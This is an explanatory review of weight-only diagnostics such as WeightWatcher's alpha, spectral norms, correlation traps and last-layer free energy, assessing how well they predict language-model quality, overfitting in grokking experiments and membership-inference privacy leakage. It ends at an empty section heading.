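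An auditor can recognise a vision transformer from the names and shapes of its layers. Dropout is harder to spot because it leaves no entry in the weights file. A model's code often shows where it uses dropout. Without that code, an auditor could not tell whether free energy was suitable for the model.

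## How well do the scores predict the quality of language models?

Alpha and similar shape measures predicted quality well in a controlled test on small translation models, while norms predicted it in the wrong direction. The evidence on published language models is weaker because most of it compares models of different sizes, which an auditor could often rank by counting parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights).

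Nearly all the models in this section are Transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine how strongly each word attends to the others, and the value and output matrices determine what information passes between them. The feed-forward layers process each word separately.

### GPT and GPT-2

Martin and colleagues used two early OpenAI models to test whether their scores could identify a badly trained model. GPT and GPT2-small have the same number of layers and nearly the same architecture, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on a larger and better dataset. They therefore treated GPT as the poorly trained model, though they gave no benchmark results for either. The table also includes three larger GPT-2 models. Lower is supposed to be better in every column, and the averages leave out the embedding layers.

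| Model | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Log alpha-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.64 | 1.72 | 7.01 | 7.28 |
| GPT2-small | 2.04 | 2.54 | 9.62 | 9.87 |
| GPT2-medium | 2.08 | 2.58 | 9.74 | 10.01 |
| GPT2-large | 1.85 | 1.99 | 7.67 | 7.94 |
| GPT2-xl | 1.86 | 1.92 | 7.17 | 7.51 |

GPT gets the best value of the five models on all four scores, ahead even of GPT2-xl, which has four times as many layers. If quality rises from the top of the table to the bottom, weighted alpha ranks five of the ten pairs of models correctly, no better than guessing. Without GPT, weighted alpha ranks five of the six remaining pairs correctly, but so does the log spectral norm.

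The cause is that some of GPT's layers have unusually small spectral norms, which Martin and colleagues regard as another case of scale collapse, like the one in the compressed image network. GPT2-small's average log spectral norm is 48% higher than GPT's, so its alphas would have had to be roughly a third lower to outweigh the difference.

GPT2-small has somewhat lower alphas than GPT. In GPT, the layers fall into two groups, one with alphas near 4 and one whose alphas rise with depth to as high as 12. In GPT2-small, one group stays near 3.5 and the other rises only slightly, with no alpha above 6. The average alpha therefore ranks the two models correctly, and the alphas of individual layers show where GPT looks weak.

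This would be more convincing if the researchers had committed to average alpha beforehand. They already knew which model was supposed to be better, and even a worthless score has a 50% chance of ranking one pair correctly. Earlier work on heavy-tailed self-regularization partly answers this objection, because it already included the conjecture that very well-trained networks would have few alphas far above 6.

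The study recommends weighted alpha for ranking well-trained models and average alpha for spotting poorly trained ones. To follow that advice, an auditor would already need to know whether a model is well trained, which is what they are trying to find out. It is more practical to compute both and examine the individual layers if the two metrics give conflicting results.

Average alpha also doesn't help much in comparing the larger GPT-2 models. It is 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for xl. Martin and colleagues describe this as a decrease with size, but the large model has the highest value and the other two are almost equal. The larger models also have more layers with unusually high alphas, the same feature that marked GPT as poorly trained. They explain this by suggesting that these models could have learned from still more data. Whether or not that is right, a model with a few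 high alphas is not necessarily worse than a smaller one without them.

### A controlled test on translation models

Yang and colleagues, a team that included Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, ran the first systematic test of such scores on language tasks and presented it at the KDD conference in 2023. They trained 360 Transformers to translate German into English, varying four settings:

- the amount of training data, from 160,000 to 2.56 million sentence pairs
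- the learning rate, with eight values
- the width, from 256 to 1,024 numbers per word
- the depth, from four to eight layers

The study measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by how closely it matches a human one. Of the 28 measures it compared, 12 need data and another 2 need the weights from before training, which leaves 14 that someone with only the finished model can use.

One test measured whether each score improved along with BLEU as each of the 360 models trained. Shape measures did best. The rate c from an exponential fit to the spectrum had the highest median correlation with BLEU, followed by the rate c from a truncated power law, which also distinguished models that were still underfitting from models that had begun to overfit.

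Another test compared finished models that differed in only one setting. Several shape measures had rank correlations close to 1 when the amount of data varied, and they also did well when the learning rate varied. Most still worked when the width varied, but stable rank failed because a wider matrix tends to have a higher stable rank regardless of what it has learned. Depth made almost no difference to BLEU, so the experiment could not show whether any score handles depth correctly.

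This is the best evidence that shape measures contain information beyond a model's size. Models that differ only in training data or learning rate have the same number of parameters, so they cannot be ranked by size.

The norms usually ranked the models backwards, because they tracked the generalization gap instead of test performance. Suppose model A has a BLEU score of 26 on its training data and 22 on test data, and model B has scores of 38 and 28. Model A has the smaller gap, 4 points against 10, but model B translates new sentences better. For the image networks that Jiang and colleagues studied, the gap was almost the same as the test error because the training error was close to zero. Language models usually do not fit their training data that closely.

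Yang and colleagues advise against reversing the norms and treating larger weights as a good sign, because the correlation has the opposite sign in other settings. They also found that some norms predicted BLEU much better when divided by the square root of the number of training examples, a number that someone with only the weights often doesn't know.

The shape measures had a serious weakness too. When Yang and colleagues compared the best-tuned models for each of five amounts of data, those with heavier tails had higher BLEU scores. But among models trained on the same data with badly chosen settings, the trend could reverse. Adding models trained with very high learning rates produced another case of Simpson's paradox, in which the shape measures gave good scores to some models that translated poorly. The researchers say that analysts often have to keep such models from biasing the results,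 but an auditor can't do that without knowing which models are badly trained.

### Published models and the effect of size

Yang and colleagues then applied the scores to 51 published models from Hugging Face, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Shape measures again did better than norms, with the exception of stable rank, but none correlated particularly strongly with quality. Most of the eight series contained only three to five models.

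The test also assumed that the larger or deeper model in each series was the better one. Counting parameters would therefore have given a nearly perfect result by definition, and no weight-only score could have done better. The test can show whether a score agrees with size, but not whether it helps choose between two models of similar size.

Among 24 small BERT models, with four widths and six depths, two scores from the same truncated power-law fit gave opposite rankings by depth. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance improved as models became wider or deeper, as expected. The rate c improved with width but got worse with depth, so it wrongly ranked shallow models above deeper ones.

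The best type of fit also changed, from truncated power laws for the translation models to ordinary power laws for the published ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the published models were probably trained for longer and on much larger datasets. If so, the right type of fit depends on how thoroughly a model was trained, which an auditor also may not know.

### Last-layer free energy on Pythia and Qwen3.5

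Wilson and colleagues tested their free-energy score on two more recent series of models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Pythia, an open family built for research. They measured Pythia's accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks a model for the last word of a passage, and Qwen3.5's on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Series | Models | Range of sizes | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6 | 410 million to 12 billion parameters | −0.66 |
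| Qwen3.5 | 6 | 2 billion to 397 billion parameters | −0.77 |

Both correlations have the expected sign. With only six models in each, however, a score unrelated to accuracy would have a correlation of −0.66 or lower about 9% of the time, and −0.77 or lower about 5% of the time. The two results together are more persuasive than either alone, but they cover only 12 models.

Wilson and colleagues' results also don't show that free energy is more useful than size, because they don't report how well parameter count predicts the accuracy of the same models. If every increase in size made a model more accurate, parameter count would have a perfect rank correlation with accuracy across the six models and would be a better guide than free energy. They compare free energy with WeightWatcher's scores only on image models, so their results don't show which score works better for language models.

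The researchers' other experiment followed individual Pythia models through training, so differences in model size cannot explain its results. The free energy of the last layer closely tracked test loss, with correlations of 0.986 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.965 for the 12-billion-parameter model. For the image models, the method had worked only when the researchers set the constant c using the point of lowest test error. For the language models, it also worked when they set c from the current weights, which requires no test data.

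Correlations over a training run are easy to overrate. Test loss usually falls steadily as a language model trains, so any property of the weights that also changes steadily will correlate with it. A developer could track such a property to monitor training, but someone who downloads only the finished model has just its final value.

Another result of the experiment fits poorly with the idea that heavier tails are better. The last layer's heaviness, h, reached its optimal value early in training. After that, the models improved while κ, the other parameter of the fitted spectrum, kept rising. A higher κ means more even eigenvalues, so the later improvements coincided with a spectrum slightly closer to that of a random matrix.

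Wilson and colleagues also computed free energy for deeper layers, although the derivation covers only the last layer. They looked at checkpoints from step 43,000 onwards. For the matrices they call "Dense", the score tracked performance well at every depth and in every size of Pythia. For the query and key matrices, the results varied by model. They were excellent for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but most layers of the 12-billion-parameter model showed a strong correlation with the wrong sign.

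An auditor who applied the score to those layers would prefer the worse versions of the model. The theory does not predict which model sizes or matrices will behave this way. Averaging over all the layers would also mix matrices where a lower score is a good sign with matrices where it is a bad one.

### Using alpha to decide how to treat each layer

AlphaPruning uses alpha to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of a model, and TempBalance uses it to set each layer's learning rate. Wilson and colleagues cite both methods as evidence that heavy-tailed scores can identify undertrained layers.

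If these methods work, alpha must carry some information about which layers matter or need more training. It doesn't follow that a model with a lower average alpha is better, because a pruning method only needs to rank the layers within one model. It can succeed even if the same alpha means different things in different models.

The results also depend on how the analyst measures alpha. When Hu and colleagues used alpha to prune 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights, the pruned model did better if they first corrected alpha for the shapes of the weight matrices. The uncorrected alphas therefore partly reflected matrix shape, and this made the pruning worse.

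Pruning is also an extreme test, so a score that helps decide which 80% of the weights to delete may not be sensitive enough to detect a mild fault in an intact model. When Martin pushed the layers of a small network towards an alpha of 2 during training, accuracy did not improve.

### Deleting the largest singular directions

If the upper end of the spectrum contains what a layer has learned, removing it should do more damage than removing something else of the same size. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* on four models with up to 14 billion parameters. In selected layers, they deleted the 1% of directions with the largest singular values. For an attention head with 128 active directions, they deleted two.

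For comparison, random edits removed just as much from the matrices but in other directions. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and DROP tests reading comprehension.

| Matrices edited | GSM8K (points lost) | DROP (points lost) | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 25.1 | 24.1 | 0.10 |
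| Value and output | 14.7 | 16.5 | 0.08 |
| Feed-forward | 17.2 | 12.0 | 0.14 |
| All of these | 32.4 | 28.7 | 0.22 |
| Random edits | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.05 |

Editing the query and key matrices cut the model's GSM8K score from 57.8 to 32.7. Across four models and five benchmarks, deleting the largest directions always did more harm than the average random edit, and the difference was statistically significant in 18 of the 20 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text barely changed, so someone who checked only perplexity could have missed the damage.

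This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the largest singular directions matter to what a language model can do. It is much weaker evidence for the usefulness of alpha. Shihab and colleagues chose layers partly because their alpha was below 2.5, but then compared directions within those layers, so the comparison does not show whether the layers with a low alpha are the ones that matter most.

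The random edits also show that the effect of a large singular value depends on the directions of its singular vectors as well as its size. WeightWatcher's main scores use only the sizes, so a matrix with the same singular values but random singular vectors would get the same alpha, even though it would compute a different function.

The five eigenvalues from the earlier example (1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10) illustrate how the scores might respond to such an edit. If we delete the 10 and keep the cut-off at 1, alpha rises from 2.04 to 2.61, which suggests a worse layer. But the log spectral norm falls from 1.00 to 0.60, so weighted alpha falls from 2.04 to 1.57, which suggests a better one. In a real layer, with many more eigenvalues in the tail, alpha would probably change less. GPT also combined high alphas with small norms, and weighted alpha was misleading there in the same way.

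Shihab and colleagues prefer another measure of how concentrated a spectrum is, the participation ratio. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. For the five eigenvalues it is 18.5²/123.25, or 2.8, so the layer is about as concentrated as one with 2.8 equally strong directions. In 12 training runs on simple arithmetic tasks, the ratio completed 80% of its eventual change a median of 360 updates before accuracy did. The fitted power-law exponent, alpha, reached that point 290 updates before accuracy. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the experiment does not establish that the ratio gives an earlier warning than alpha.

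The table compares each model's median participation ratio, computed from its query and key matrices, with its average score on the five benchmarks before any edits. This small comparison uses their results, but they do not make it themselves.

| Model | Parameters | Participation ratio | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 5.5 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 6.2 | 57.9 |
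| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 6.9 | 57.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 7.4 | 54.2 |

A lower ratio goes with a higher score in every case, even though the four models come from different developers. But ranking the models by parameter count gives the same order. Four models are also too few to rule out chance, and these medians include only layers that passed a check requiring data. A better test would compare many models of about the same size, so that parameter count could not explain the result.

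### Warnings about gpt-oss

In February 2026, Prakash and Martin used WeightWatcher on two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Both had what they called an unusual number of layers with an alpha below 2, which the tool flags as overfitted. They also reported correlation traps, another of the tool's warning signs, and concluded that these anomalies "may hurt LLM performance in unpredictable ways".

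In November, Martin published similar histograms for the two models and described the warning ranges as heuristic. Neither paper connects the flagged layers to a measured fault, such as a task on which the models do worse than comparable unflagged models. For now, the flags are a hypothesis about where the models may have problems.

Alphas below 2 may not indicate serious damage, since the 2021 survey also found them in widely used models. Prakash and Martin caution that what a particular alpha means can depend on context, and that some very well-trained models have layers with alphas far above 2 for reasons nobody fully understands.

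The deletion experiments suggest another reason for caution. The layers that Shihab and colleagues edited all had low alphas, and the largest singular directions in those layers were important for reasoning. Trying to repair a flagged layer by shrinking its largest singular values could therefore remove something the model needs.

Researchers could test the warnings by slightly reducing the largest singular values in flagged and unflagged layers of gpt-oss, by the same amount in each, and measuring performance on new tasks. If the flagged layers have overfitted, changing them should improve performance, or at least harm it less than changing the unflagged layers. Researchers could also compare gpt-oss with models of similar size and ability to see whether the number of flagged layers is related to any weakness.

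### Fine-tuned and mixture-of-experts models

Many of the models people download are base models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, to follow instructions or do a particular job. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so the spectrum of a fine-tuned weight matrix may mostly reflect the base model. To examine the change on its own, Martin subtracted the weights of several Qwen2.5 base models from those of their instruction-following versions and fitted alpha to the difference.

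An auditor can do the same if the developer has published both versions. The histograms describe what fine-tuning changed, but Martin does not use them to predict which fine-tuned model performs better. Thresholds based on complete weight matrices may not apply to these differences.

The largest singular directions seem to remain important after fine-tuning. Shihab and colleagues repeated their edit on the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, and its GSM8K score fell from 79.1 to 55.6, compared with 77.8 after random edits. A Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned for mathematics lost 20.9 points after the edit and 1.2 after random edits.

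They also used these directions to speed up fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small addition to each weight matrix instead of the whole matrix. When the addition started from the largest singular directions, with extra weight on the strongest, the model reached a target score on GSM8K after 540 updates. Standard LoRA took 920, and PiSSA, an existing method that also starts from the largest directions, took 680. The final scores were too close to PiSSA's to show a difference. Faster training does not show that the spectrum predicts how good the finished model will be.

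Mixture-of-experts models are a larger gap in the evidence. In these models, each word passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, so each expert learns from only part of the training data. This could give an expert's matrices different spectra from an ordinary layer's. The gpt-oss models have this design, which might explain some of their unusual alphas, although neither paper tests that explanation. Shihab and colleagues say they have not tried their edits on mixture-of-experts models or on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

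## Can the scores reveal overfitting or leakage of training data?

Correlation traps are a promising sign of one kind of overfitting, because they appeared in small networks as test accuracy collapsed after far longer training than usual. But the same networks had no traps earlier in training, when they had memorised their training data and did badly on new data. The evidence on leakage is weaker. Some WeightWatcher scores correlate with how easily an attacker can tell which records a model was trained on, but the correlations depend on the dataset and on how researchers measure the attacker's success.

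### Training far past the peak

In grokking, a network reaches near-perfect training accuracy early, but its test accuracy stays low for a long time and then rises abruptly. Many explanations of the delay involve weight decay, but *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which the delay can persist without it.

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, studied what happens when training continues long after test accuracy has improved. They trained a three-layer network with 200 units in each hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit. They multiplied the random starting weights by eight and used no weight decay. Training ran for ten million updates of 200 images each, or two million passes through the training set.

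Training accuracy was close to perfect by 100,000 updates. Test accuracy peaked at about one million and fell to about 50% by ten million. Prakash and Martin call this last phase anti-grokking. The final test accuracy was still well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, although the abstract of their extended paper, from February 2026, describes a fall "back to chance". The table shows that paper's figures for the two hidden layers.

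| | 100,000 updates (memorised) | 1 million (peak) | 10 million (collapsed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer alpha | 5.0 ± 0.7 | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
| Second-layer alpha | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |
| Average alpha | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| First-layer traps | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| Second-layer traps | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Alpha fell throughout, so it passed its supposed ideal value of 2 between the peak and the end. According to Prakash and Martin, traps had emerged by then and test accuracy had already declined. An auditor who received the network at that point would see an excellent alpha in a model that had already become worse.

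It is also unclear whether alpha gives early warning. In 2025, Prakash and Martin wrote that alpha's drop below 2 "directly precedes and coincides with" the loss of accuracy, but in the 2026 version they place the drop "just after" the loss.

The first layer's alpha of 0.9 is also odd, because the usual formula always gives more than 1. They describe fitting the tail with an upper limit as well as a lower one, which would allow smaller values.

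### Measures that missed the collapse

Prakash and Martin compared their scores with four measures from earlier research on grokking:

- The overall norm of the weights rose continuously.
- Activation sparsity, the share of units that are nearly inactive, had similar values at the peak and after the collapse.
- Absolute weight entropy, a sum computed from the sizes of the weights, fell sharply during the collapse, although researchers had proposed a sharp fall as a sign of generalization.
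- Local circuit complexity, which measures how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights become zero, stayed almost flat.

The norm and the entropy need only the weights, and both changed with the collapse. In another experiment, with starting weights multiplied by four instead of eight, the norm averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 around the peak and 27.6 after it. But nobody knows what norm a healthy network should have, so someone with a single file cannot interpret the number. The best argument for using traps to judge a finished model is that their count can be compared with zero, the number expected in a random matrix.

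### Memorising without traps

The first column of the table matters most to an auditor. At 100,000 updates the network had overfitted in the ordinary sense, memorising its training images and doing badly on new ones. Yet it had no traps, and neither layer had an alpha below 2. Prakash and Martin interpret the first layer's alpha of about 5 as a sign of undertraining, but 5 is only at the edge of their healthy range, so an auditor who didn't know the network's history would have little reason to reject the network.

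Traps can also appear in a network whose accuracy stays close to its peak. In a control experiment with a small amount of weight decay, test accuracy slipped slightly from its peak and then held steady for a long time, but the network still ended up with two traps in its first layer and one in its second. Fewer traps in the first layer did go with less damage, but the collapsed network also had one trap in its second layer.

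### Modular addition

The February 2026 paper adds a second task, in which a one-layer Transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Its training accuracy was 100% in all three phases, while its average test accuracy rose from 40% to 97% and then fell to 68%.

| | Before grokking | Peak | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alpha | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Layers with alpha below 2 (of eight) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
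| Average traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.88 |

Here alpha rose at the collapse instead of falling, and ended close to its value before the network learned to generalize. When the network was at its best, alpha averaged 2.02, as the theory predicts. But the rule that an alpha below 2 means overfitting would have flagged half the layers at that point and none after the collapse.

Prakash and Martin point out that this network's spectra follow a power law from end to end, not only in the tail, which makes alpha hard to fit. Traps distort the fit further. Prakash and Martin conclude that nearly all the layers overfit in every phase, and that the late rise in alpha reflects "catastrophic forgetting". But a network that gets 97% of unseen sums right is not overfitted in the usual sense. If both a fall and a rise in alpha can accompany a collapse, an auditor can learn little from alpha alone about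 whether one has happened.

Traps were more consistent. All eight layers had between three and seven of them after the collapse, and none had any before it.

### How the claim changed

In 2025, Prakash and Martin reported that alpha alone could distinguish all three phases. In February 2026, after adding the addition task, they made traps the primary signal and alpha the secondary one. By November 2026, Martin was describing traps and an alpha below 2 as two separate routes to overfitting. Revising a theory as results come in is reasonable, but the early results helped suggest the claim about traps, so they are not an independent test of it.

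The two versions also differ in how many traps they list at peak accuracy. The 2025 paper's main table lists one in each hidden layer of the digit network, and the 2026 table lists none. The 2025 entry is probably a mistake, because the accompanying text says neither layer had traps before the collapse, and another table gives zero for the first layer. If the entry were right, the second layer would have had one trap both at peak accuracy and after the collapse, and only the first layer's count would have changed.

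Prakash and Martin (2026) provide better evidence in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*. They trained the digit network ten times, shuffled each layer 50 times at every checkpoint, and added a GPT-2-style model trained on a composition task. Trap counts rose as test accuracy fell in all three settings. Kurtosis, a simpler statistic that measures how extreme the most unusual weights are, tracked the fall in accuracy in the GPT-2-style model but not in the addition network.

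Suppressing a trap improved performance on new data more than an edit of the same size to the largest weights did. This suggests that some traps contribute to the harm, whereas the earlier results had shown only that traps and harm occur together.

The same paper finds that some traps have no effect on behaviour and that some even support correct predictions. To estimate a trap's influence, Prakash and Martin feed random inputs through the model and compare its outputs with and without the trap. This test needs no real data, but it is not a weight-only diagnostic because it requires running the model. It also measures only how much the trap affects the outputs, and labelled examples are needed to determine whether the effect is good or bad. An auditor who has only the weights can count traps but cannot tell which ones are harmful.

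It is also unclear how far these results apply to models people use. The digit network has about 199,000 weights and was trained with two million passes over a tiny dataset, very unlike how developers train large language models. Prakash and Martin say that the effect of the traps in the gpt-oss models "remains to be tested". Martin, who develops WeightWatcher, co-wrote all of these studies, so a replication by an independent group on larger networks would be especially valuable.

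Trap counts from different papers may not be comparable either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify crashes, counts an eigenvalue as a trap if it exceeds the random range by three standard deviations of the fitted tail. WeightWatcher's definition depends on a shuffling step, which this definition does not mention.

### Producing a trap deliberately

Martin and Hinrichs had already produced a trap on purpose. They trained another three-layer MNIST network at six learning rates, from the default of 0.01 up to 32 times that, with five random starts at each rate. Test error fell as the learning rate rose to 16 times the default. At 32 times the default, a trap appeared in the first layer, the layer's alpha dropped below 2, and errors rose sharply. Reducing the batch size to a single image affected alpha and the errors in almost the same way.

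But the error rose on both the training and test data, so this network had failed to train properly rather than overfitted. The experiment also doesn't show that the trap caused the errors, since too high a learning rate could cause both. Martin and Hinrichs write that a trap may cause the fall in alpha, or both may result from the same problem, and that some apparent traps may reflect a harmless shift in the average weight. A trap is therefore a reason to investigate a layer, but it doesn't identify the fault.

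Another of their experiments weakens the case for treating an alpha below 2 as a sign of overfitting. When they trained only the first layer and froze the others, the first layer's alpha fell well below 2. Test error could still fall after that, though more slowly.

### Deciding whether a model may leave a secure facility

Overfitting can also matter for privacy. A network often gives more confident answers for records it was trained on than for similar new ones. A membership inference attack uses such differences to test whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

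Leakage is a practical problem for trusted research environments, secure facilities where researchers work with sensitive data. Before a model can leave one, its owners must show that it does not disclose information about the people in its training set. A standard check is to attack the model, but the strongest attacks take a lot of computation. To test whether a record was in the training set using the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the auditor trains many "shadow" models, some with the record and some without it. The auditor then checks whether the real model's loss on that record looks more like the losses of the models trained with it or those trained without it.

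In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) asked whether WeightWatcher's scores could replace this attack. They trained 44 networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a table of 58,310 records with 180 numerical features. Each group of 44 covered 11 combinations of depth and width, two learning rates, and training with or without weight decay. They attacked the networks using LiRA with 64 shadow models.

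They measured the attack's success in two ways. The first, AUC, is the chance that the attack rates a randomly chosen training record as more likely to be in the training set than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives 0.5. The second is the share of training records the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only one in 1,000 outside records. The second measure is better at detecting attacks that do little better than guessing overall but can still expose a few people with near certainty.

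The table gives Spearman's rho between each measure and the attack's success. A positive number means that networks with higher values leaked more.

| Measure | Overall, CIFAR-10 | Overall, Volkert | Few false accusations, CIFAR-10 | Few false accusations, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Log alpha-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Alpha | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
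| Generalization gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

Stable rank correlates strongly with overall attack success on CIFAR-10 and moderately on Volkert, in both cases more strongly than the generalization gap does. Alpha has almost no correlation on CIFAR-10 but matches stable rank's on Volkert. For attacks with few false accusations, the log alpha-norm has the strongest correlation on CIFAR-10. On Volkert, stable rank's correlation is slightly stronger than the log alpha-norm's, but it has the opposite sign from stable rank's correlation with overall success. A facility that used stable rank to find leaky models would get contradictory results depending on which kind of leakage it cared about.

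WeightWatcher treats lower values of alpha and the log alpha-norm as signs of a better model, but here lower values went with more leakage at low false-positive rates. A good score on either metric therefore doesn't show that a model keeps its training data private.

### Stable rank and the size of the network

As with the translation models, a layer's width may explain much of its stable rank. In a large square matrix of random entries, the largest eigenvalue is about four times the average, so the stable rank is about a quarter of the width. An untrained layer has a stable rank of about 128 if it is 512 units wide, and about 1,024 if it is 4,096 units wide. Preen and Smith's networks ranged between these widths, so their stable ranks would have differed greatly even before training.

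Bigger networks can also memorise more. Preen and Smith accept that stable rank seems to work mainly as a proxy for a network's capacity. If so, the facility might do just as well by looking up the layer widths or counting the weights. Their table of correlations doesn't include the number of weights, so it can't show whether stable rank adds anything beyond that count.

Their own networks could provide a better test. Each of the 11 shapes has four versions that differ only in learning rate and weight decay. If stable rank reflects memorisation and not just size, it should also order the four versions of each shape by how much they leak.

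### Screening models without held-out tests

A facility has to make a decision about each model, so Preen and Smith also tested whether the scores could pick out risky ones. They called a network risky if the attack correctly identified more than 1.5% of its training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of records from outside the training set. For CIFAR-10, that means identifying more than 750 of the 50,000 training images while wrongly flagging about ten of 10,000 other images. The table shows how often each measure gave the riskier score to the risky network in a pair of one risky and one non-risky network. Guessing would give 50%.

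| Measure | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| Log alpha-norm | 79% | 70% |
| Alpha | 75% | 74% |
| Stable rank | 67% | 29% |
| Generalization gap | 47% | 79% |

Alpha is the most consistent measure here, although it was inconsistent for overall success. It still gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong. Stable rank does worse than guessing on Volkert, so a facility that adopted it based on the CIFAR-10 results would tend to clear the riskier networks.

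That reversal shows why held-out validation matters, and Preen and Smith did none. They chose the most promising scores, and fitted formulas combining them with the generalization gap, on the same 44 networks they used to report the results, so some of the apparent accuracy may come from chance features of those networks. The networks also have only 11 different shapes, which makes them less varied than their number suggests. A convincing test would fix the score, formula and threshold in advance and apply them to new networks trained on a different dataset.

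The combined formulas explain 82% of the variation in the attack's overall success on CIFAR-10 and 62% on Volkert, but only 19% and 16% of the variation in its success when few false positives are allowed. Preen and Smith call their regressions suggestive and note that they tested only simple fully connected networks and one attack. They did not test Transformers or text data.

Unlike someone who has downloaded a model, the facility holds the training data, so it can calculate the generalization gap and run a proper attack. Spectral scores are attractive here because they take little compute. Other low-compute methods use the data to give more detail. For example, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) proposes a first-pass filter that picks out individual high-risk records without training shadow models. WeightWatcher gives one score for the whole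 model, so it cannot identify whose record is exposed.

Wrongly clearing a leaky model is also much worse than wrongly flagging a safe one, which only wastes computing time on an unnecessary attack. If a leaky model is cleared, people's private information may leave the facility, and the facility cannot recall the model once others have copied it. With error rates like these, a facility could reasonably use the scores to decide which models to attack first, but not to justify releasing a model without attacking it.

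## What can detectors trained on many models' weights find?

A fixed score such as alpha or stable rank can put worse models above better ones in a new collection. Researchers can instead learn from examples which features of the weights matter. They gather many models whose accuracy (or some other property) they already know, turn each model's weights into a list of numbers, and train a predictor to estimate the property from the list. Applying the predictor to a new model is still a weight-only diagnostic. These predictors can be very accurate on models that resemble their training collection, and some can find backdoors, but they are much less reliable on unfamiliar models.

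### Predicting accuracy from simple statistics

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks, 30,000 on each of four image collections: MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every network had the same four-layer design with 4,970 weights, but the researchers chose the training settings at random, including the learning rate, the dropout rate and the share of the training data used.

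They computed seven statistics of each layer's weights: the mean, the variance, the smallest and largest values, and the three quartiles. They did the same for the biases, which gave 56 numbers per network. They then fitted a predictor made of many small decision trees to half the networks and tested it on the other half. The table shows the predictor's R² for different inputs. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average accuracy.

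| Input to the predictor | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 layer statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| Seven statistics for the whole network | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Training settings | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

The statistics predicted accuracy better than the training settings did, so they carried information beyond those settings. Keeping each layer's statistics separate also improved the predictions. A nearly linear formula using the same 56 statistics reached only 0.727 on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the relationship between the statistics and accuracy involves thresholds or combinations of statistics. WeightWatcher averages one quantity over all the layers, so it cannot capture such a relationship.

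The high R² partly reflects how easy it is to spot the many networks that had learned almost nothing and scored about 10%, the same as guessing. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with two of the algorithms, the largest bias in the final layer was below 0.1 in every near-chance network and above 0.1 in the rest. R² would probably be lower among competently trained networks, which are what an auditor usually has to choose from.

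### New datasets and architectures

Unterthiner and colleagues also applied each predictor to networks trained on the other three image collections. Kendall's tau between predicted and true accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for networks trained on the predictor's own collection. The predictors therefore still ordered 80–90% of pairs correctly. However, the predicted accuracies themselves were often far off. Most MNIST networks scored above 60%, while the best CIFAR-10 network scored about 56%, so a predictor trained on networks from one collection had learned the wrong range for the other.

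A harder test used 216 much larger ResNets in three widths, trained on colour CIFAR-10 images. The predictor could use only the final layer's 14 statistics, because every architecture has the same number of these. Tau between its predictions and test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths, which means it ranked about 64%, 80% and 66% of pairs of networks correctly.

The predictions matched training accuracy slightly better than test accuracy. The small networks had hardly overfitted, so their training and test accuracies were nearly the same and the predictor could not learn to distinguish the two. A predictor trained on such a collection could give a good rating to a network that has memorised its training data.

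These results are roughly in line with alpha's on networks of equal depth in the 2020 contest, though the comparison is loose because the networks were different. It suggests that a trained predictor has a large advantage over WeightWatcher on networks similar to those it was trained on, but that this advantage may disappear on less similar ones. The predictor also needed 15,000 networks of known accuracy, while alpha needed none.

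### Learned summaries and larger models

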